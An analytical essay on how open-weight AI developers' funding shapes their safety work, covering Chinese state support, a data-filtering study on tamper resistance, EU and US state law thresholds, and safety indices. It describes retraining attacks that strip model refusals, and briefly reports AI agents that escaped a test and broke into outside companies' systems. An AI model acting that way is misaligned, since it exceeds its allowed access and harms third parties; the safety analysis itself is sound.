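Ai2 tests whether its chat models refuse harmful requests and accept harmless ones, and it has published WildGuard, a model that screens prompts and answers. But Ai2 warned in the model card for the chat versions of OLMo 2 that they had only limited safety training. A company trying to sell to banks might have hesitated to publish that warning, which suggests that charitable funding made Ai2 more candid about its safety work but did not pay for much of it.

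### How Chinese public money reaches developers

China uses several of these arrangements. *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford University policy brief (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), says the Chinese government has supported open models mostly by creating favourable conditions and less by subsidising developers directly. Public money still reaches private companies through computing, investment and procurement.

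The state has supported the construction of computing centres, and some cities issue vouchers that cover part of a company's cost of renting computing power. A voucher lowers the cost of both dangerous-capability evaluations and larger training runs. Unless the city reserves part of the money for testing, the company can spend all of it on improving the model.

State investors own shares in some developers, including Z.ai, and some local governments fund projects that work with open-source communities. DeepSeek seems to have built its early models with little or no direct state support. A state shareholder could ask for safety tests, or push for speed if it mainly wants to catch up with the United States.

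Public agencies are also customers. By March 2025, at least 72 local government agencies had adopted their own versions of DeepSeek's models. State media described local data offices and technical partners adapting the models and sending feedback to the company. Meinhardt and colleagues report that DeepSeek has installed models on agencies' own machines to meet their security and compliance needs. Like banks, these agencies mainly want to protect their own data and services.

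Government support can end quickly. Meinhardt and colleagues warn that a serious accident or a national security threat could lead Beijing to restrict open-weight development, and that its officials are already more worried about misuse. A developer that relies on official goodwill therefore has a reason to prevent such an accident, even if no grant or contract mentions safety.

### Political rules and severe harm

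The most detailed duties on Chinese developers concern content, and they apply whether or not a company takes public money. Rules from 2023 require generative AI services for the Chinese public to uphold "core socialist values" and to avoid material that threatens state power or national unity. A technical standard from 2024 lists 31 risks under the categories of political values, discrimination, commercial misconduct, violations of people's rights and unreliable answers in sensitive services. To meet the standard, a model must refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should not answer.

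A company can check compliance with China's content rules using a list of forbidden subjects and staff who know the rules. To test for severe harm, it needs biologists and security specialists to measure what the model enables someone to do. A developer could employ a large compliance team and still not know whether its model would help someone make a pathogen. Z.ai has to follow the content rules because it serves customers in China, yet CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often than US models did.

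The two kinds of work overlap, because the same methods can train a model to refuse a question about Tiananmen Square or one about nerve agents, and a filter for one subject can be adapted to the other. Open weights undermine both kinds of work. In February 2025 the US search company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek-R1 that it had retrained to answer politically censored questions. Someone with worse intentions could use a similar method to remove refusals about weapons.

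An outsider who counts refusals or compliance staff could easily overestimate how well a Chinese developer protects people from severe harm. K2 Horizon's regional tests could mislead in the same way, because they can mix prompts about violence with prompts that mainly offend local norms.

### Public research on safer weights

Some public money goes to research on how to make any open model safer. A good example is a 2025 project by EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, and the UK government's AI Security Institute. The resulting paper, *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025), examined whether a model would resist harmful retraining if it had never learned the dangerous material. Seven of its ten authors worked at the institute.

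They filtered the training data in two stages:

1. A keyword list picked out documents with at least two suspicious terms, such as names of pathogens. More than 90% of documents passed this check and needed no further review.
2. A small language model, trained partly on examples labelled by experts, read the remaining documents and decided which to remove.

The second stage used about 0.83% of the computing power needed to train the model. The whole filtering run took a day and a half on 80 NVIDIA H100 chips, or about 2,900 chip-hours. At an assumed rental price of $3 per chip-hour, the run would cost less than $9,000, which even a small public project could afford. Building and testing the filter would have added staff time.

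The team then trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. One learned from unfiltered data. Another used the strongest filter, which skipped the second stage and removed every document the keyword list had flagged, around 8% to 9% of the total. A third used the second stage for the last part of training, which kept more harmless biology in its data. The team compared the filtered models with versions of the unfiltered model that had "circuit breaking", a defence added after training that scrambles the model's internal processing of dangerous subjects.

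To measure dangerous knowledge, the team used public multiple-choice questions on topics such as virology and bioweapons. A model that always picked the longest answer would score 46%, well above the 25% expected from guessing, so the team removed questions that models could answer without reading them and added a harder version in which the model judged each answer separately.

Before any tampering, both defences worked about equally well. The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder version, while circuit breaking did slightly better on ordinary multiple choice. Neither noticeably damaged unrelated abilities. The difference appeared when the team attacked the models:

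| Attack | Filtered data | Circuit breaking alone |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining on about 300 million tokens of dangerous biology | Resisted for up to 10,000 steps | Failed much earlier |
| Retraining on ordinary encyclopedia text | No change | Quickly stopped working |
| Giving the model a passage that contains the answer | Failed | Resisted |
| Retraining combined with a passage that contains the answer | Failed | Failed |

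The second row also matters to ordinary customers, because a bank that adapts a filtered model to its own documents would not accidentally weaken this protection. The third row shows the main weakness, which is that a filtered model lacks dangerous knowledge but can still use it if someone supplies it, for example through a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone with such a tool could also read the material directly, so the model might add little.

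The results have other limits. The questions test factual knowledge about biology, and making a weapon takes much more than facts. The models were far smaller than Kimi K3 or Muse Spark Open. Each long retraining attack took 17 hours on two chips, which would cost roughly $100 at the same assumed price. The well-funded attacker that OpenAI imagined for gpt-oss could continue far beyond 10,000 steps. Filtering out hacking knowledge would also be harder, since much of it is ordinary programming.

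OpenAI had much less success filtering biology data for gpt-oss, and it is difficult to find out why. O'Brien and colleagues noted that several leading developers had mentioned filtering their data, but that none had given precise details of what it removed or how it measured success. The publicly funded team released its code, data and models, and also reported a failed attempt to make models harder to retrain by training them on false biology.

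Commercial developers have little incentive to pay for research like this, but governments and charities can pay for it once and let every developer use the result. This can lower the cost of a safeguard, though developers still have to choose to use it. In their 2026 survey, Casper, O'Brien and many colleagues still described the results of filtering as mixed.

### Freedom from sales pressure

Supporters of public funding can fairly argue that it removes some bad incentives, because a public developer doesn't need to drop safeguards that annoy customers or rush out a model before investors lose patience. Apertus and OLMo are more open than almost any commercial model, and *Deep Ignorance* relied on that kind of openness. It used the design of EleutherAI's Pythia model and a public dataset because the team needed to know exactly what each model had been trained on.

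However, the pursuit of prestige can also create deadlines. HUMAIN announced its model at LEAP, a large technology conference in Riyadh, before the safety training was complete, and K2 Horizon launched before its training data was released. Officials who want to show that their country can compete will usually prefer a high score on a well-known benchmark to a long report on misuse.

Governments may also undervalue harm that happens abroad. Switzerland has roughly 0.1% of the world's population, so if a model's harm fell evenly on everyone and the Swiss government counted only harm to its residents, it would count about 0.1% of the total. In the earlier illustration with invented numbers, a developer with that share and no revenue would spend nothing on safety unless the expected harm exceeded about $9 billion. Real governments would probably do more, because they have treaties, reputations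 and officials who care about foreigners, but public ownership alone does not make a developer responsible for everyone who downloads its model.

Small budgets are a problem for only some public developers. A university group may struggle to afford a worst-case fine-tuning evaluation. The Saudi and Emirati developers have wealthy state sponsors, so if they omit this test, lack of money is unlikely to be the reason.

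Lower capability makes the lack of expensive testing less worrying, because an attacker would usually choose a stronger model. Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub* lists the largest K2 Horizon model at 37.8 on a general index of ability, compared with 48.6 for GLM-5.3. 24/7 Wall St.'s *MBZUAI's K2 Horizon 375B Leaps 30 Points and Ships Its Weights Free* (2026) gives it a score of 47 on the same index, on which GLM-5.3 had scored 60 in August. The sources probably use different versions of the index, but in both, K2 Horizon scores about 78% as much as GLM-5.3. However, K2 Horizon gained 30 points over its predecessor, so a public developer whose models are weaker today may not stay behind for long.

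Public projects increasingly start from ready-made models, which makes data filtering harder for them. HUMAIN could not use filtering to remove what M3 had already learned in training, and any government that starts from another developer's weights has the same problem. Such a government could choose a base model whose developer filtered the training data, or pay a developer to train one. Several governments could share that cost, since they would all need much the same filter.

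## Laws that tie safety duties to revenue

Under some recent laws, a developer's duties depend on its funding model. In the European Union, a developer can lose an exemption by charging for its model. In California and New York, the strictest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

### The EU exemption for open-source models

The EU's AI Act sets duties for providers of general-purpose AI models, which include large language models. These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025 and depend on how the developer releases the model and how dangerous it could be.

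| Duty | Free and open-source model | Other general-purpose model | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright policy and public summary of training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Technical documentation, including test results, for regulators | No | Yes | Yes |
| Information for companies that build on the model | No | Yes | Yes |
| A representative in the EU, if the developer is based elsewhere | No | Yes | Yes |
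| Evaluating and reducing systemic risk, and reporting serious incidents | No | No | Yes |

The European Commission (2025), the EU's executive body, explained the exemption in guidelines issued in July. Open models help research and economic growth, and a developer that publishes the weights, the architecture and instructions for use has already provided much of the transparency the Act is meant to ensure. But weights reveal little about the training data, so the copyright and data duties remain.

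The exemption saves developers paperwork. It doesn't excuse them from testing for dangerous capabilities, because the Act requires such tests only for models with systemic risk. Waiving the requirement to appoint a local representative may matter more for enforcement, since it can leave regulators without a nearby contact for a developer in Beijing or Abu Dhabi.

### Licences and payments that end the exemption

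To qualify, a developer must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model for free. It may require users to credit it or to share modified versions on the same terms. The Commission rules out licences that allow only research, require extra permission above a certain number of users, or require a separate commercial licence for particular uses. A developer may restrict dangerous uses if the restrictions are proportionate and do not unfairly target groups of users.

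A developer must also avoid what the Commission considers monetisation, which includes:

- free academic use combined with payment for commercial use or for use above a certain scale
- paid support without which the model would not work
- access only through the developer's own platform, if users have to pay or see advertisements
- collecting personal data as a condition of access, unless the developer uses it solely for security

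A developer can sell optional services, such as hosted access, support or private installation, and keep the exemption, even if those services include a premium version with more features. It loses the exemption if it charges large companies for a licence.

The Act slightly discourages revenue sharing, even though revenue sharing can give a developer more reason to make its weights safer. It adds paperwork for developers that choose revenue sharing and spares those whose licences let rival hosts keep all the revenue. The paperwork probably costs too little to influence a company that hopes to earn 30% of a cloud platform's sales, but it could matter to a small developer.

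### The threshold for systemic risk

The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, whatever their license. The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that providers of such models, including open-source ones, must notify the Commission and take steps to ensure the model's safety and security. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A provider can argue that its model does not have systemic risk, and the Commission can also designate models on its own initiative.

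A common estimate of the computing used to train a language model is

C ≈ 6·N·D

where N is the number of parameters that the model uses for each token and D is the number of training tokens. A model that uses all of its 70 billion parameters would reach 10^25 operations after about 24 trillion tokens. Many of the largest models use only a fraction of their parameters at a time. One that uses 50 billion for each token would reach the threshold after about 33 trillion tokens, even if it had a trillion parameters in total. Size alone therefore doesn't settle whether Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3 is over the line.

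The developer must also count later training and the computing it used to generate private training data. It can leave out evaluations and red teaming, so careful testing will not push a model over the threshold. It can also leave out the computing used to train a stronger model whose outputs it used as training data. A developer could therefore copy a stronger model's abilities and build a dangerous model with relatively little computing of its own, and the computing counted toward the threshold would understate the risk.

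People who modify a model take on a provider's duties only if they change it significantly. The Commission's rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. Removing a model's safeguards takes far less compute, so someone who does it would probably not take on those duties.

### Three funding models under the EU rules

Z.ai published GLM-5.3-Flash under the MIT licence and also sells access to it through an API. Customers can run the weights elsewhere, so the API is optional and the exemption should apply if Z.ai publishes enough about the model's design and use. If training took more than 10^25 operations, the exemption does not apply under any licence.

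It is harder to say whether the larger GLM-5.3 qualifies for the exemption. Until Z.ai released the weights, customers could use the model only through Z.ai's own service, which looks like the exclusive paid hosting that the Commission treats as monetisation. A developer that stages a release this way may have to prepare full documentation for the first stage. That is a modest penalty for a practice that can improve safety. The licence also requires the highest-revenue hosts to pass a security review. The Commission accepts safety conditions, but revenue is a poor measure of the danger a host poses, so GLM-5.3 might not qualify even now that its weights are available.

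**A model with a revenue-sharing licence.** Moonshot AI's terms for larger hosts of Kimi K3 closely match the Commission's example of requiring payment for use above a certain scale, so K3 almost certainly falls outside the exemption. Moonshot must therefore provide documentation and appoint an EU representative. If K3 also has systemic risk, which is plausible for such a large and capable model, Moonshot would have these duties under any licence and would also have to evaluate the model and report incidents.

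Apertus is funded by grants, which are not monetisation because users pay nothing. It should therefore qualify for the exemption if its licence meets the conditions, and its developers already publish more than the exemption requires. The waiver for representatives also helps them because Switzerland is outside the EU. By the estimate above, the largest Apertus model would have needed roughly 24 trillion training tokens to reach the threshold. A public developer with more money could exceed it, and state funding would not then exempt that developer.

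How a developer is funded therefore matters most for models below the threshold. Above it, Z.ai, Moonshot and a university would all have the same duties, although a university would find them much harder to afford.

### Fines and enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their providers, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The maximum fine is 3% of global annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

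The two limits, €15 million and 3% of turnover, are equal at a turnover of €500 million. Below that, the maximum fine stays at €15 million, which is a larger share of a smaller company's revenue. Z.ai's total revenue in the first half of 2026 was about $142 million, calculated from its accounts. If it earned the same in the second half, a €15 million fine would be more than 5% of its annual revenue. For a company with IBM's revenue of over $60 billion, the maximum fine would be at least $1.8 billion.

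The Commission can also ask a provider to withdraw a model from the market. For an open-weight model, this could stop the developer's own sales and perhaps those of large hosts, but it wouldn't remove copies people have already downloaded. A warning before release would be more useful, and the Commission encourages developers of the riskiest models to cooperate with it during training.

The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which mainly delays rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as those in regulated products. The law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* confirms that the amendments do not suspend or defer the duties on general-purpose models. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists eight main changes, none of which alters the open-source exemption. One change extends relief, such as lower penalty caps, to companies with fewer than 750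 staff and up to €150 million in turnover or €129 million in assets. It is unclear whether those caps apply to fines for general-purpose models.

Developers can show that they comply by following the EU's voluntary code of practice, and the Commission may reduce a fine for a company that does so. Mistral signed the code, while Meta, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, declined. A company that doesn't sign has the same legal duties but must explain how it meets them in another way, and it may receive more requests for information and model access.

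Enforcement began with limited resources, with only 36 people in the evaluation unit (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). On 24 August the AI Office, which supervises these models for the Commission, sent its first formal requests for information, with extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By October it was also investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents broke into other companies' systems, according to Constantin (2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). That case concerns how agents behaved under their developers' control, so it won't settle what the Commission expects from a developer that publishes its weights.

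### Revenue thresholds in California and New York

The two US state laws classify developers first by computing power and then by revenue. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, covers "frontier developers", which have trained or begun training a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU threshold. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

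New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, originally defined large developers as those that spent more than $5 million on computing for one frontier model and more than $100 million on computing in total. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes how the state replaced this spending test with California's revenue test before the law took effect. The table uses the amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*.

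| | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Duties of every frontier developer | Basic transparency report, and serious incident reports within 15 days | The same report, and serious incident reports within 72 hours |
| Extra duties of large developers | Publish and follow a safety framework, summarise severe-risk assessments for each new model, and report on risks from internal use | The same, plus a disclosure statement and a share of the regulator's costs |
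| Maximum penalty for a large developer | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one |

Large developers must disclose much more than others. The basic report covers the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses, restrictions and contact details, but needn't include any safety results. Moonshot's model card for Kimi K3, which has no tests of misuse, already includes much of this information. A large developer must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk by the time it releases the model, and state how far outsiders were involved. The civil penalties also apply only to large developers, which leaves the states with little leverage over the others.

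Even large developers keep a lot of discretion. According to a California Assembly analysis, SB 53 sets no particular standards for the disclosures and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risk. New York gave up a stronger rule, which would have stopped a company from releasing a model if its own tests found an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*. That rule would have suited open-weight models particularly well because developers can't take back weights once they publish them.

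Neither law exempts open weights. Both define deployment broadly enough to include letting others copy or modify a model. But the duty to report incidents depends on the developer learning about them, and a developer can't see what people do with their own copies.

### Who falls below the thresholds

Several developers of capable open models earn less than $500 million a year. To count as large in 2027, Z.ai would need to earn about $358 million in the second half of 2026, two and a half times its first-half revenue. That first-half revenue was about five times the figure from a year earlier, so Z.ai could reach the threshold soon. Moonshot's annual recurring revenue passed $300 million in June, and a successful deal with the large cloud companies could raise it above $500 million.

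Whether a law measures training spending or revenue matters a lot for Reflection AI, which is funded mainly by investors. FutureSearch estimates that Reflection pays SpaceX $150 million a month for computing power. If most of that goes on training, Reflection could have exceeded New York's original $100 million limit within weeks. Under the amended law, it could train several generations of models and still have only the basic duties, because investors' money is not revenue.

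Both states also count the revenue of a developer's affiliates, meaning any company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares a controlling owner with it. Alibaba's revenue therefore counts for Qwen, and a small laboratory owned by a large company would be treated as large even if its models earned nothing. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* warns that affiliates could include major investors. Because the definition depends on control, Alibaba's stake in Moonshot would matter only if it gave Alibaba control of the company.

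New York's law might not cover a state-funded institute such as the one behind K2 Horizon, because its definition of a developer lists companies, individuals and other non-governmental organisations. New York also exempts its own accredited universities when they do academic research on AI models.

Some developers will never reach the computing threshold, so their revenue won't matter. By the estimate above, a model that uses 50 billion parameters for each token would need more than 330 trillion training tokens to reach 10^26 operations. Later training and privately generated data could reduce that number, but a capable open model could plausibly stay below the threshold, in which case its developer would have no duties under either law.

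### The US voluntary review programme

MacCarthy (2026) writes in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that little is known about the federal government's voluntary programme for reviewing new models, but that it "apparently" excludes open-weight models from both Chinese and American developers. MacCarthy attributes the exclusion partly to a campaign by NVIDIA and the newly formed Little Tech Association against proposals to restrict Chinese open models. In MacCarthy's view, the campaign went too far by also sparing open models from safety review. Open models can still face other government tests, such as CAISI's assessments of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3.

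If MacCarthy is right, the exclusion could affect how companies release their models. Meta disclosed in August that its closed Muse Spark 1.1 had reached the internet during a cybersecurity test and altered an outside company's systems. At the time, Meta was planning to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, and it did so in October. MacCarthy argues that a plan to publish the weights is no reason to test the newer model less thoroughly. A company might avoid a review by promising to publish the weights later, although it is unclear how the programme treats a model that starts with hosted access.

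A review of an open model can measure what the model can do without its safeguards, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. The government would need this information before an irreversible release. Opponents of such reviews argue that the results would mean little because users can remove the safeguards afterwards, but testing without safeguards answers that objection. MacCarthy instead replies that people can also get around a closed model's safeguards by fine-tuning it or by training another model on its outputs. This reply is weaker because it understates the difference between open and closed models, since a closed developer can still cut off a user.

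A review also needs consequences, but critics doubt that a ban could work once copies of a model have spread around the world. MacCarthy answers that most people get models from sites such as Hugging Face or run them on large clouds, and that US law can reach both. Enforcing a ban through them would deter ordinary users and businesses much more than a well-funded attacker with its own machines.

### Should income decide who has safety duties?

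Supporters of revenue thresholds want to spare small developers. SB 53's stated aims include "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". Much of the cost of compliance is fixed, because a company needs lawyers, specialists and a reporting system however many customers it has. If these cost a hypothetical $3 million a year, a company with $500 million in revenue would spend 0.6% of it on compliance, while one with $20 million would spend 15%. A small developer might respond by staying below the computing threshold or by spending less on the safety tests themselves.

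EU law offers some support for this view. *The Science and Practice of Proportionality in AI Risk Evaluations* (Mougán, Morlock et al., 2026) explains that EU regulators must choose measures that work, that restrict companies no more than necessary, and whose burden does not clearly outweigh the benefit. A regulator could therefore ask less of a small developer with a weak model. But the benefit of testing a dangerous model does not depend on its developer's revenue, so proportionality is a poor argument for exempting a small company that develops frontier models.

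Revenue is also easy to check. A developer knows last year's figure before it releases a model, and an auditor can confirm it. Nobody can apply a test based on dangerous capabilities until someone has evaluated the model, and that evaluation is what the law is meant to require.

The main objection to tying safety duties to revenue is that a model's danger depends on its capability, not its developer's income. Transformer cites Safe Superintelligence, a start-up with no revenue that is thought to be doing large training runs. A model's weights are equally useful to an attacker whether the developer paid for them with sales, investment or a grant. Özcan and colleagues argue that openness should depend on demonstrated safety, and note that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release.

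Revenue is a particularly poor measure of how widely an open-weight model is used. In Nagle and Yue's 2025 data, open models earn about a sixth as much per token as closed ones. At that rate, an open model would bring in about $83 million for the same usage that earned a closed model $500 million, and other hosts would take part of it. People who run the weights privately would add no revenue. An open model could therefore spread very widely before its developer reached the threshold.

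California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in future and that the state may then need further laws. By 1 January 2027 and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definitions needed to make the "large" category cover "well-resourced" frontier developers. Counting investment as well as revenue would fit that aim. Moonshot, which has raised billions of dollars from investors, would probably count as large if its models passed the computing threshold, while a university group with a modest grant would still fall outside the category.

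## Comparing safety practices across developers

California and New York tie safety duties to how much money a developer earns. Published comparisons of developers allow a rough check on whether the source of that money also matters for safety. Paskov and colleagues reviewed how developers test open-weight models for RAND, a US research organisation. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores companies on how much they disclose. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, grades companies on their safety practices.

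| Comparison | Sample | Date of evidence | What the reviewers judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paskov and colleagues | 37 families of open-weight models | Releases from 2025 to April 2026 | Whether testing suited the risks of open weights |
| Wan and colleagues | 13 companies, five with an open-weight flagship model | Flagship models as of May 2025 | 100 yes-or-no questions about disclosure |
| Future of Life Institute | Nine companies | Up to 3 June 2026 | 37 indicators, graded by seven outside experts |

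None of these researchers set out to study funding, so any link between funding and safety practices has to be inferred by sorting their results afterwards. The evidence also stops before the second half of 2026, when Moonshot AI, Z.ai, Mistral and Meta released the models described in earlier sections.

### Testing for the worst case

Paskov and colleagues argue that developers mostly use tests designed for closed models, which miss the particular risks of open weights. They propose four criteria for what they call proportional evaluation. Of the 37 model families, one met all four criteria and most met none.

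The result is a serious criticism of open-weight developers in general, but it doesn't show how funding models differ, because only one of the 37 families succeeded. If the families were spread evenly over six funding models, each group would have about six. The group with the successful family would have a success rate of about 16% and the other five would have 0%, entirely because of one developer's decision.

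In a smaller review, Casper and colleagues report results for each developer. Using download figures from October 2025, they selected the ten most downloaded organisations on Hugging Face that had released a general-purpose model that year, and the most downloaded model from each. They then checked each model's documentation for five kinds of safeguard.

| Safeguard | Developers that mention it |
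|---|---|
| Curating training data for safety | Alibaba, Google, IBM, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI |
| Training the model to resist tampering | None |
| Testing a tampered version | OpenAI |
| Staged release | None |
| Tracing copies after release | None |

The four developers missing from the table are DeepSeek, Z.ai, the South Korean company LG and a university group in Beijing. Descriptions of data curation ranged from a few sentences by Alibaba and Google to a dedicated section by IBM. Casper and colleagues warn that their review is not a scorecard, and that a developer may use a safeguard without mentioning it.

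The two reviews share an author, Stephen Casper, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also describes worst-case testing of open models as uncommon, but it cites both reviews for this claim.

Data curation is the only safeguard here on which the developers differ, so it allows a small test of whether safety practices vary with revenue model. A developer counts as subsidised if it or its parent company earns most of its money from something other than its open models. Seven of the ten qualify, including OpenAI because it sells closed models. Six of those seven mention data curation, and none of the other three does. If the six mentions were distributed at random among the ten developers, all six would fall in the subsidised group one time in 30.

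The apparent effect of funding may instead reflect country, which fits the data slightly better. All five US developers mention data curation, compared with one of the five others, and a split that favourable to the US group would occur by chance one time in 42. Neither figure is strong evidence, because it is easy to find a pattern in ten cases by trying several ways to sort them.

### Which companies disclose most

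Wan and colleagues contacted 23 companies. Seven prepared their own reports, and the researchers compiled reports for six others from public documents. Two team members scored each answer separately and agreed 89% of the time. Companies could then submit corrections, which raised the average score by about ten points. The score for AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer with business customers, rose by 19 points.

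The five companies with open-weight flagship models averaged 50 out of 100, and the eight with closed ones averaged about 35. IBM accounts for much of the gap, as the other four open-weight developers averaged about 39. Of the 1,287 ways to pick five of the thirteen companies, 199 (15%) give an average of 50 or more, so the lead could easily be a coincidence.

Part of the 15-point gap also follows automatically from publishing the weights. Doing so earns a developer one point and reveals much of the information covered by four other questions, which concern the model's design and origins. Open-weight developers averaged 3.2 points on those four questions, compared with 0.5 for closed developers. The five questions together account for about a quarter of the gap.

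The type of customer divides the companies more sharply than openness does. The table gives every company's score.

| | Open-weight flagship model | Closed flagship model |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly business customers | IBM 95, AI21 Labs 66 (average 80.5) | Writer 72, Amazon 39 (average 55.5) |
| Consumers, or a mixture | DeepSeek 32, Meta 31, Alibaba 26 (average 29.7) | Anthropic 46, Google 41, OpenAI 35, Mistral 18, Midjourney 14, xAI 14 (average 28.0) |

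Open-weight developers lead by less than two points in the bottom row. The four companies with mainly business customers averaged 68, against about 29 for the other nine. Only three of the 715 possible groups of four would average that high, so chance is a poor explanation for the gap. Willingness to take part is a better explanation, since all four prepared their own reports, which tends to raise a score. But among the seven companies that did so, the four business-focused ones still averaged 68, against 36 for Google, Meta and OpenAI.

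The sample may still make companies that sell to businesses look more transparent than they are. Microsoft, NVIDIA and Cohere were among those that declined to take part. One company said it refused because this kind of transparency was not appropriate for enterprise-focused companies. If the more secretive business suppliers stayed out, the real difference is smaller than the published one.

The pattern also depends on how the researchers classified Mistral. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's summary page, counts four business-focused companies and leaves Mistral out of that group, although enterprise contracts are a prominent part of its business. Adding Mistral weakens the pattern but does not eliminate it. The business-focused average falls from 68 to 58, and 27 of the 1,287 possible groups of five companies (2%) have an average at least that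 high.

### How much of the transparency score concerns safety

Ten of the 100 questions deal directly with the model's risks and the measures that reduce them, including whether the company tested for risks before release, who outside the company did so, and whether its safeguards work. Most of the questions cover other subjects, such as energy use, data workers' pay and the number of users.

| Group | Average on all 100 questions | Average on the ten safety questions |
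|---|---|---|
| Open-weight flagship (5) | 50.0 | 3.6 |
| The same, without IBM (4) | 38.8 | 2.3 |
| Closed flagship (8) | 34.9 | 3.4 |
| Mainly business customers (4) | 68.0 | 6.0 |
| Consumers, or a mixture (9) | 28.6 | 2.3 |

Open-weight developers' lead over closed developers almost disappears on the safety questions, and they fall behind if IBM is excluded. IBM scored nine out of ten, Anthropic and OpenAI seven each, Meta one and Alibaba zero. Business-focused companies still lead as a group, which fits the idea that business customers pay for documentation and for protection against their own losses. But a company can earn many of these points with ordinary tests of bias or reliability, so a high score does not mean it has tested for catastrophic misuse.

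None of the index's 100 questions covers safety spending. One covers the total cost of the model, which only IBM and Writer disclosed. IBM, the highest-scoring company in the index's history, put the cost of its Granite 3 8B model at $10 million, with $4 million for processing data and $2 million each for finding good training settings, the final training run and later training. It gave no separate figure for safety.

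### The safety grades

The Future of Life Institute asked its seven reviewers to grade companies against absolute standards and let them decide how to weigh the indicators. It then averaged the grades on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.0 (A). "Existential safety" in the table covers plans for preventing the most extreme harms, such as losing control of an AI system.

| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
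|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B− | B− | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B− |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C− | B− |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D− | C− | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D− (0.88) | F | C− | D− | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− (0.87) | F | C− | D− | F | D− | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D− | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D− | F | F | F | D− |
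| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D− |

The five graded companies known largely for open-weight models (Meta, Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral) average 0.77, while the other four average 1.90. Open-weight developers came out ahead in the transparency index, and the results differ mainly because the institute did not grade IBM or AI21 Labs. Among the eight companies that appear in both indices, the closed developers score higher on average in both. For transparency, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI average 34, while Alibaba, DeepSeek, Meta and Mistral average 27.

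Answering the institute's survey may also explain some of the grades. The five companies that answered, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai, hold the top five places. If answering were unrelated to the grade, the chance of this would be 1 in 126. Companies that do more safety work may be more willing to answer, but answering also gives reviewers more to credit and is itself one of the 37 indicators. Z.ai finished only 0.01 ahead of Alibaba, which did not answer. The institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether such a small gap reflects more than one reviewer's preference.

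The panel's views could also affect the results. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that several reviewers are prominent researchers or advocates with strong concerns about advanced AI. A panel less worried about loss of control might give the existential safety grades less weight. That would raise most companies' averages but probably change their order only a little, since six of the nine received an F on existential safety.

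### Why the two indices disagree about a company

The two rankings are fairly similar for the eight companies in both indices, with a rank correlation of 0.79 (1 would mean an identical order and 0 no relationship). DeepSeek's rank differs the most, from fourth of the eight for transparency to seventh for safety.

DeepSeek's transparency points came largely from technical disclosure. It earned three of four points for information about the model and four of nine for computing, where it ranked third after IBM and Writer. It earned one of five for risks and none for monitoring after release. Wan and colleagues weight every question equally, so a company that discloses little about risk can make up the points by describing its hardware. The safety reviewers gave no credit for such technical disclosure and judged DeepSeek on matters such as its governance and safety framework, for which it received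 an F.

Publishing weights earns a developer a point for transparency in one index but can count against it in the safety index, where one indicator measures how well a company protects its safeguards against fine-tuning. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Protecting Safeguards from Fine tuning* (2025), a grading sheet from the previous edition, records "Frontier model weights protected" for some closed developers and notes that Z.ai had fully released GLM-4.6 without tamper-resistant safeguards.

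Mistral complained to Axios that the index penalises open developers in this way. It argued that businesses can add the controls they need to an open model, and that independent scrutiny is a check on a few companies deciding what is safe. The complaint is fair for that indicator, although the danger the indicator records is real. But the complaint can't explain most of Mistral's result. Mistral also received an F for governance, which covers company structure and whistleblower protection, and a company can protect whistleblowers whether or not it publishes weights. Other open-weight developers received higher grades.

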